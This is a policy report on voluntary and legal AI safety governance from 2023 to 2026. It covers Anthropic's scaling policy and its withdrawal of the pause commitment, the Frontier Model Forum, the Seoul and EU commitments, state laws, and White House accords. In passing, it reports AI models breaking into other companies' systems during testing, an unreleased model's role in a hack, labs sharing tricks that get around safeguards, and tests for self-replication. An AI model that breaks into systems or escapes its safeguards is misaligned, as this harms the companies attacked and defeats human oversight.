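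A safety test gives labs different incentives. Suppose each of two labs earns $10 million if both spend a month testing, and $9 million if both skip the test, because customers trust AI less. If only one lab tests, it earns $6 million and the other earns $12 million. Each lab earns more by skipping the test, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both tested than if both skipped. The labs need some way to punish one that breaks an agreement to test, but a consortium has little power to punish members that can leave.

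The labs would also disagree about where to set the threshold, because the same rule restricts some of them more than others. A lab that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. A developer that publishes the weights can't stop users from removing such a filter, so it may have to make the model itself less capable or withhold the weights. Each can sincerely believe that the threshold that suits its business is the right one, and the evidence is rarely strong enough to settle the argument.

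MCP shows the difference within a single document. An application that ignores the message format won't connect. But the 2025 version of the specification only recommended that a person be able to refuse an AI's use of a tool, and stated that the protocol could not enforce its security principles. A developer can leave out that safeguard and still have a working product, possibly a more convenient one.

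Even a simple format can be hard to agree on when it affects who pays. In 2025 the IETF began work on a way for websites to indicate whether AI companies may use their content. The technical part is a few words in a file, but publishers and AI companies wanted different things from them, and the group missed its original target of August 2025.

Companies sometimes agree on demanding safety standards, usually when someone else makes it expensive to refuse. In the early twentieth century, after a series of deadly explosions, American states made boiler makers follow an engineering society's code. Insurers could put similar pressure on AI companies. Armilla's chief executive said at Appia's launch that shared criteria would make AI systems easier to insure.

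For now, the labs could agree on how to report a safety test without agreeing on what counts as passing. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what such a report should disclose, including which system the testers examined, what tools it had and how they tried to bring out its abilities. A common report would require little of each lab and make weak tests easier to spot. It would also let a government set the pass mark, which is probably right, since most of the people at risk from a pathogen are not the labs' customers.

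## The Frontier Model Forum and the spread of company safety policies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to a safety association, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in July 2023. It publishes advice and passes warnings between labs, but it can't make them act on either. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required safeguards matched to its models' dangerous abilities. Other labs wrote their own versions, and by July 2026 the European Union and three American states had built the idea into their rules. This is the best evidence that AI companies can start a norm that governments then enforce. But the rules mostly hold each lab to a policy it writes for itself, and by July 2026 Anthropic had dropped the hardest promise in its original policy.

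### What the Forum does

Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum still had six members at the end of 2025. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it and it does not lobby. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board of six, with one employee from each member, and revenue of $3 million in the latest year, about 3% of INPO's budget in 2010. The companies' founding announcement, the Forum's *Our purpose*, also promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, but the annual report lists no such board.

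The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports released by the end of July 2026. The reports explain how to test a model for dangerous abilities, set thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. One brief describes an emerging agreement among the labs on when a model's biological knowledge calls for more safeguards. Labs are not required to follow any of this advice.

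The Forum also manages a $12 million research fund, which its founders and several philanthropies set up in 2023. The fund gave 23 grants worth about $9.2 million in two rounds. It supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Every AI lab can use a test like this, so no single lab has much reason to pay for it.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous new abilities. If OpenAI discovers a trick that gets around its safeguards, for example, Anthropic can check whether the same trick works on its own models. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged collections of such tricks but gives no numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether members share embarrassing discoveries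 or only convenient ones. The Forum planned to invite other frontier developers to take part.

Some of the sharing also serves commercial ends. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange information about Chinese competitors that copy their models' abilities by collecting the models' answers. This is a safety concern because a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but the labs would also lose customers to a cheap copy. Chinese labs are unlikely to join an association that helps its members defend against them.

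Companies must have some safety procedures to join the Frontier Model Forum. A 2024 copy of its *Membership* criteria included reviews that could delay or stop a release, and at least three years of financial support. But the Forum does not inspect labs, certify models or fine anyone, and its founders gave it no mandate to do so. This may make it easier for members to share information, since a lab would hesitate to report a weakness to a body that could punish it. The Forum's limited role also helps explain why three of the founders are planning SAFA as a separate organisation.

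### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when handling dangerous germs. The policy put Anthropic's own models at the second of several AI Safety Levels. A model would reach the third level if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, where a catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would also reach that level if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks meant to reveal an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

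Anthropic's policy required it to protect its systems well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights before it trained a level-three model. Before releasing the model, it had to let experts try to misuse it and confirm that they found no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay the release if it could build such a model before the safeguards were ready. A competitor's release of a dangerous model would not justify Anthropic releasing one too, although the policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency.

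The policy also addressed abilities that appear partway through training. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, had grown fourfold. It would set the warning signs to appear while the model was still a sixfold increase away from the dangerous level. A model that fell just short of the warning signs at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level.

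In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods could not predict such buffers with confidence. The next version of its policy dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days late and, in other rounds, had not used some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal, and it deserves some credit for reporting them.

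Anthropic's policy credits Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the nonprofit that later became METR, with developing the general framework. The British government also asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed it

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. It also tied safeguards to a model's abilities, but rated each model from "low" to "critical" in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored "medium" or below with its safeguards in place, and would stop developing one that remained "critical". The framework gave the company's board the right to reverse management's decisions.

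Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which kept the thresholds but was less definite about what would happen when a model reached them. If a model approached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company could put the model on hold or take other precautions.

Recruitment may be one reason competitors copied the policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" driven partly by hiring. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. This is plausible in a business where a few hundred researchers matter a great deal, but Amodei has an obvious interest in the story. Government deadlines probably mattered too. Google DeepMind published its policy four days before a summit in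 Seoul where companies promised to write such policies.

The labs also copied each other's exceptions. In October 2024 Anthropic widened its emergency clause to let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. In a revision two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable protections, though it promised to say so publicly. The same revision removed persuasion from the abilities OpenAI tracked under its framework.

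### The promises made at Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The policy had to set the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep them below it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

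The commitments therefore kept Anthropic's most demanding idea and extended it well beyond the big American labs, to companies such as South Korea's Naver, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). But each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own compliance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

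The next day, 27 countries and the EU said they aimed to develop shared thresholds before the Paris summit, the law firm Freshfields reported. China was not among them. The summit produced none, so the companies kept their own.

Of the 20 companies that made the commitments, 12 had published a policy by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. None of the other eight faced a penalty. According to METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks separately, and Samsung wrote a policy for AI that runs on devices. 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, the only three Chinese companies that signed, had published nothing that counted as a policy, and neither had Inflection, Mistral or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

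The big American labs published policies, but not always on time. xAI had only a draft by the Paris deadline and released the finished version in August 2025. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published a safety report on it. Sixty British members of parliament later accused the company of breaking the spirit of the Seoul promises.

Published policies can also lack detail. In 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the 12 policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. The criteria are demanding for a new field, and a careful company could score badly because it wrote little down. But few policies specified precisely which abilities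 would make a company stop development, which makes them hard to break.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, had experts grade the companies' wider safety work in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, each with a C+. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent AI from threatening human existence.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The duty normally applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice that explains how to comply until harmonised standards are ready. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that independent experts led the drafting, in a process open to companies, academics and civil society. The labs could comment on the text but did not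 control it.

The Code's safety chapter is much like the labs' own policies. A developer sets levels of risk, plans safeguards for each and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. The Code also requires developers to send the policy and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, report serious incidents and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators. They must also consider harmful manipulation, a requirement that came three months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The Code requires less openness than the Seoul commitments, because developers can give the full policy to the regulator and publish only a summary.

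The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral, which had not published the policy it promised at Seoul, thereby agreed to write one for European regulators. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta is still bound by the law and, like any developer that stays out of the Code, must show the European Commission that it complies in another way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Many labs would delay a release to avoid a fine of that size.

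### Three state laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a tougher AI safety bill in 2024 but signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. It took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that the revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies, though start-ups dispute that it does.

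SB 53 kept the published safety policy and made following it a legal duty. A developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and must not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, a much lower bar than Anthropic's in 2023. But the law contains no general duty to stop, so it doesn't require a developer to pause if the developer's policy doesn't mention pausing.

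New York nearly went further than California. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments replaced the ban with rules close to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. Lehane later praised the state for showing that other states could adopt the approach, which is true, although New York had to give up the bill's strongest provision to do so.

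Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the rules on safety policies and audits start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* that the law strengthens channels for whistleblowers inside companies and stops cities and counties from writing their own AI rules.

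| | Who checks | Must a developer stop if safeguards fall short? | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Anthropic | Yes | None |
| Seoul commitments | Each company | Yes, in extreme cases | None |
| EU Code and AI Act | The Commission, with outside evaluators for many models | Yes, if it judges the risk unacceptable | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | State officials | Only if its own policy requires it | $1 million per violation |
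| New York's RAISE Act | A new state office | Only if its own policy requires it | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent auditor every year | Only if its own policy requires it | $3 million for a repeat violation |

The American fines are small. Even for a company that just reaches the $500 million revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek the fines, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A lab may worry more about disclosing a violation to customers and investors.

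The companies influenced these laws directly as well as by example. Anthropic helped to pass all three, according to Amodei. In Illinois, legislators changed the bill partly in response to Anthropic's concerns. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the amendments clarified who could carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect trade secrets. They also delayed the start date and confirmed that private citizens could not sue. Some of these changes make audits more workable, but without private lawsuits, only a single official can enforce the law.

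### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that it was high either. Longer laboratory trials might have settled the question, but stronger models were available by the time the trials finished.

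Anthropic also argued that a single company could not put some of the safeguards for future models in place alone. The highest security level defined by RAND, a research organisation, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers this level "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in as the risks grew, but the US government had become more interested in competitiveness.

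The central argument was that if one lab paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts it, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

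Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe another reason for the change. A lab that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has an incentive to find that the model hasn't crossed it, similar to the incentive of banks that modelled their own risks under Basel II. Removing the pause gives the lab less to lose by assessing its model honestly, but the result also has much less effect on what the lab does.

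Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The old policy would have required stronger security against theft by governments for more capable models, whereas the new one recommends it to the whole industry. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. These reports could be more informative than anything the old policy required. But Anthropic sets the goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

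According to Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund are more forgiving, partly because the old policy already had an exception for competitors and they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They still fault the company for letting people believe the promise was binding, and they worry that other labs will weaken their policies without publishing more in return.

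A lone pause might well have achieved little, and withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it quietly. But every lab can say at any time that its competitors are moving ahead. If that is enough reason to drop a safeguard, company policies will restrain the labs least when competition is most intense and the risk of cutting corners is greatest.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* retains some conditional promises to delay. It commits the company to hold back a highly capable model if Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, or if every competitor that has one can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The first condition would rarely apply, since Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The second would fail if one competitor with such a model could not make that case.

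Anthropic has since shown that it can slow down without a rule requiring it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November 2026 announcement that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had forced the decision. The delay is evidence that Anthropic's concern about safety is more than advertising. But Anthropic chose when to begin the delay and can choose when to end it, and competitors can't easily adopt the standard it is trying to meet if they don't know what that standard is.

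### What the laws left to the companies

SB 53 did not prevent the February change because it lets a developer revise its safety policy as long as the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so it could rewrite its voluntary policy without changing the document that regulators look at. The EU Code still commits Anthropic, as a signatory, to go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, but Anthropic proposes the criteria for that judgment.

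Companies worked out the form of the rule with help from ARC Evals, and governments made it binding. Because labs had already experimented with it, legislators could describe it in a bill and knew it was feasible. They then covered labs that had refused to join, required reports and set fines, which neither the Forum nor the Seoul summit could do. But neither companies nor governments have set a common limit on how dangerous a model may be, so an auditor in Illinois could confirm that a lab had fully followed its policy even if the policy was weak.

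In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposes that Congress write the approach of the three state laws into federal law and then stop the states from adding to it (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the states have already created something close to a national framework. Under the federal version, states could no longer build on each other's laws, as Illinois did when it added audits to what California and New York had done. If Congress takes away the states' power to strengthen the rule, it should give a federal agency the power to set the missing limit.

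## Pledges made to the White House in 2023 and 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, so two presidents have asked companies for promises instead. Joe Biden's White House announced eight promises in July 2023. They had no deadlines and no system for checking them, and researchers later found public evidence for only about half of what the companies had promised. In September 2026, Donald Trump signed an accord containing four more promises. It has deadlines and calls for outside auditors, but fewer companies signed it, and it sets no penalty for breaking it.

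### The eight promises of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises on 21 July 2023, listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights from theft and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated content, publish their systems' abilities and limits, study harms to society such as discrimination, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

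Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it and still keep its pledge. When the second group joined, the White House changed the pledge to cover models more powerful than each company's own best.

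The 2023 promises were meant to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Biden partly replaced them in October 2023 with an order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No one withdrew the promises, but the government had not made anyone responsible for checking them.

### What the companies could show

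*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the 16 companies had kept their promises. Some promises, such as "protecting children", were too vague to check directly, so the researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, for example whether a company limits which employees can access its model weights. Two researchers independently answered every question for each company, using only what that company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

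The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Amazon and Meta each got 67% and IBM 53%, while eight others scored between 37% and 50%. Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, got 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on harms to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
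| Testing by insiders and outsiders | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Letting outsiders report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

Both figures for protecting weights come from the study, which gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. Protecting weights has the lowest score under either figure.

The score for marking content is too high because half the companies made no audio or image models, and most of those got full marks without doing anything. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

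The score for protecting model weights may be too low, because a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. Only one of the eight promises was to publish anything, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. But at least one company had published evidence of each of the three security measures in the rubric, and others could presumably have done so without helping thieves.

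High scores also warrant some caution. All 30 questions count equally, so a company that did nothing to protect its model weights could still score 90%. Every company also got a point for having a forum to share information just because it belonged to a consortium run by the government's AI Safety Institute, though only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

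The study can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed and had no scores from before July 2023. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other signatories, but most members are large developers that might have tested their models anyway.

They recommend that future promises be specific, fit each company's role in the industry, and come with regular public evidence of compliance. A standard report six months after signing would have answered many of their 30 questions.

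### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The Trump administration's first voluntary scheme of 2026 can't be scored this way because the public can't read it. It came from the June order on testing models' hacking abilities, which gave officials no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). On 4 August officials presented the finished framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it.

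Most of the known details come from unnamed sources in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). A developer can hand over a nearly finished model up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies review it in a high-security setting. During the review, the company's own employees would reportedly have limited access to the model. This limit could be one of the framework's best features, since most proposals ignore what labs do with models before release. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved in that summer's hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

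The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most and those of many smaller American developers.

Those smaller developers avoid a review that could delay a release, but they complain that customers may see reviewed models as approved by the government and avoid the others. Some developers don't know whether they could submit an open-weight model. They also worry that a few dominant companies are shaping the rules in private; only a handful of companies attended the briefing.

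The complaint seems fair, because even if the tests have to stay secret, the government has little reason to hide which kinds of model are eligible or how it chooses the "trusted partners" who get early access to the most powerful models. Critics with different views on regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook only companies can read won't protect the public. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

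### Four promises on a single page

The White House published its next agreement, the accord of 29 September, the day Trump signed it. The idea came from Mark Zuckerberg, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which relays reports by Semafor and Politico. Zuckerberg discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, then sent a draft to other executives. Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped win their support, and some of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

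Zuckerberg had opposed government review of models before release, and none of the accord's four steps requires such a review. In August, Meta had become the third big lab to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during testing.

The accord is less than 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Each company promises four things:

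- "robust internal controls" that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team with the authority to deal with the risks it finds
- an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the company's board to review the findings

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signers as Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but their companies did not sign it, though both had signed the 2023 pledges. Only five of the 16 companies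 that made the 2023 pledges made the new ones.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means it isn't legally binding. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The companies were already doing or had promised some of what it contains. Earlier the same day, Trump had promised that the government would not limit AI development.

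### The deadlines set in December

Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee the government's approach. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. In October its leaders warned companies that late reporting of incidents and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force is building a system for labs to warn the government early about hacks and other failures. Its 120 days run out in mid-February 2027.

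The September text had no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on five dates, which Stan lists from the White House's statement.

| Deadline | Promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
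| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether the public will learn the result |

The last promise is weaker than the others. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by that date.

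The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors are supposed to check. Because the standards are internal, the audits could have the same weakness as those Illinois will require.

The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, receive its report two years later and still meet every deadline. By then the Illinois rules, which start in January 2028, would apply. The accord could get large developers audited up to a year earlier than the state will, but only if the developers choose to act quickly.

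The accord also doesn't define who may carry out an audit or what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might even hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably get more business if the government required accreditation. That is one reason to be careful with the proposed remedy. Another is that a strict accreditation rule could shut out small research groups that know more about dangerous models than most audit firms do. The gap in the accord exists regardless of Desai's commercial interest, and it would take little effort to follow Desai's suggestion that auditors disclose their commercial ties to the company before they start.

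The lack of a penalty is harder to fix. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, and has done so over broken privacy promises. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's leaders. The FTC would have a fairly simple case against a company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor, but it would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

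### The case for dated promises

The deadlines are still a clear improvement on 2023. Wang and colleagues had to write 30 questions and search hundreds of documents to find out what companies had done. In January 2027 a journalist will be able to ask six companies who their auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

An internal team and a board committee could also prevent some failures. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack. Employees might have been taken more seriously if they could have gone directly to independent directors. But the directors would also have to be willing to delay a product, which the accord doesn't require.

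Supporters can also argue that the accord prepares the way for a law. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and Zuckerberg called it "a start". Legislators would learn from a year of audits what auditors can find out and how much access audits require. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work.

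But there is little sign that a federal law is coming. Duball reports that Trump still opposes one, and that Johnson called the House's earlier AI proposals "obsolete" and agreement on new ones "elusive". Trump signed the accord three years after the 2023 pledges, and the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that treating voluntary promises as a permanent solution could produce a decade of them with "no enforceable accountability".

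### What other governments could build on

Promises like these spread easily across borders. The Biden administration consulted 20 other governments, including those of Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and Nigeria, about the 2023 commitments. It intended the commitments to support the G7's work on AI. The G7 published a code of conduct with 11 similar commitments in October 2023, and companies made further promises in Seoul in 2024. Governments could agree to this kind of text quickly because it required no new laws and left the details to the companies.

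Enforcement is much harder to extend to other countries. If France wanted to rely on American audits instead of testing every American model itself, French officials would need to know who the auditor was, what the auditor examined and what Washington would do if a lab failed. The accord might help them identify the auditor, but each company decides what the auditor examines, and Washington has not committed to any response if a lab fails. The August framework is even less useful to France because its terms are secret.

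A foreign government would also have to consider how long the arrangement might last. Biden's reporting order lasted less than fifteen months, and the 2026 accord depends on the interest of President Trump, who has rejected global regulation of AI. He was no keener on working with China. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked on the day of the accord, according to Rugaber and colleagues. The week before, however, the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

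The audits are the part of the accord most likely to be useful abroad. If the six companies had their auditors use the same published criteria and released a summary of each report, other governments could compare the labs and decide which results to accept. The labs could do this without waiting for Congress. SAFA, the standards body that three of them are planning, could write the criteria.

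## State-led routes: the United Nations, China's organisation and the European treaty

In July 2026, all 193 members of the United Nations met in Geneva for their first dedicated talks on governing AI, but the format did not let them negotiate rules. Nine days later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create an AI organisation based in China, with no Western members. The Council of Europe already had an AI treaty that imposes legal duties, but each country can choose how to apply them to companies. The United States, home to most frontier developers, opposes giving any international body authority over AI.

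### How the UN got a panel and a Dialogue

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for stronger global governance of new technologies in 2021, five years before the Geneva meeting. An advisory group later recommended a scientific body and a regular policy discussion, and member states accepted both ideas in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created a 40-member scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

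*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the Dialogue as an informal place for governments, companies, academics and civil society to compare practices and discuss the panel's evidence. It meets for two days a year alongside an existing summit and does not draft treaties. The UN gave it no new money from the regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and the staff of existing organisations.

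The case for using the UN is that other bodies leave out most of the world. Camelli and de Mooij of New York University count 118 countries that take no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance. More than 150 countries have none of the large computing hubs that AI work depends on. The G7 can agree on technical standards faster, but its members can't claim to speak for those countries.

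Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to produce a "roadmap" with annexes that governments would negotiate. The first annex would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared categories of risk and minimum levels of disclosure. This would be more useful than another declaration of principles, but the Dialogue can't negotiate, and after Geneva it had a mandate for only one more session. Governments would have to give it a new mandate before it could do what the paper proposes.

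### What the scientific panel found

The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. In its first report, presented in Geneva, the panel said that governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act.

According to Brookings, the report also found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. The length of software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. At that rate, agents would handle tasks about 2.7 to 5.7 times as long by the Dialogue's second session, ten months after the first.

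The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This is probably the right choice for a panel that needs both the US and China to take its findings seriously. But a small country with no AI experts of its own learns that the risks are growing and gets no advice on what to do about them.

The panel is also limited to assessing existing research, and it can't require a lab to hand over anything. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in July that the report did not establish the panel's independence. The EU told the Geneva meeting that the panel must work "free of any external pressure or influence", according to *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

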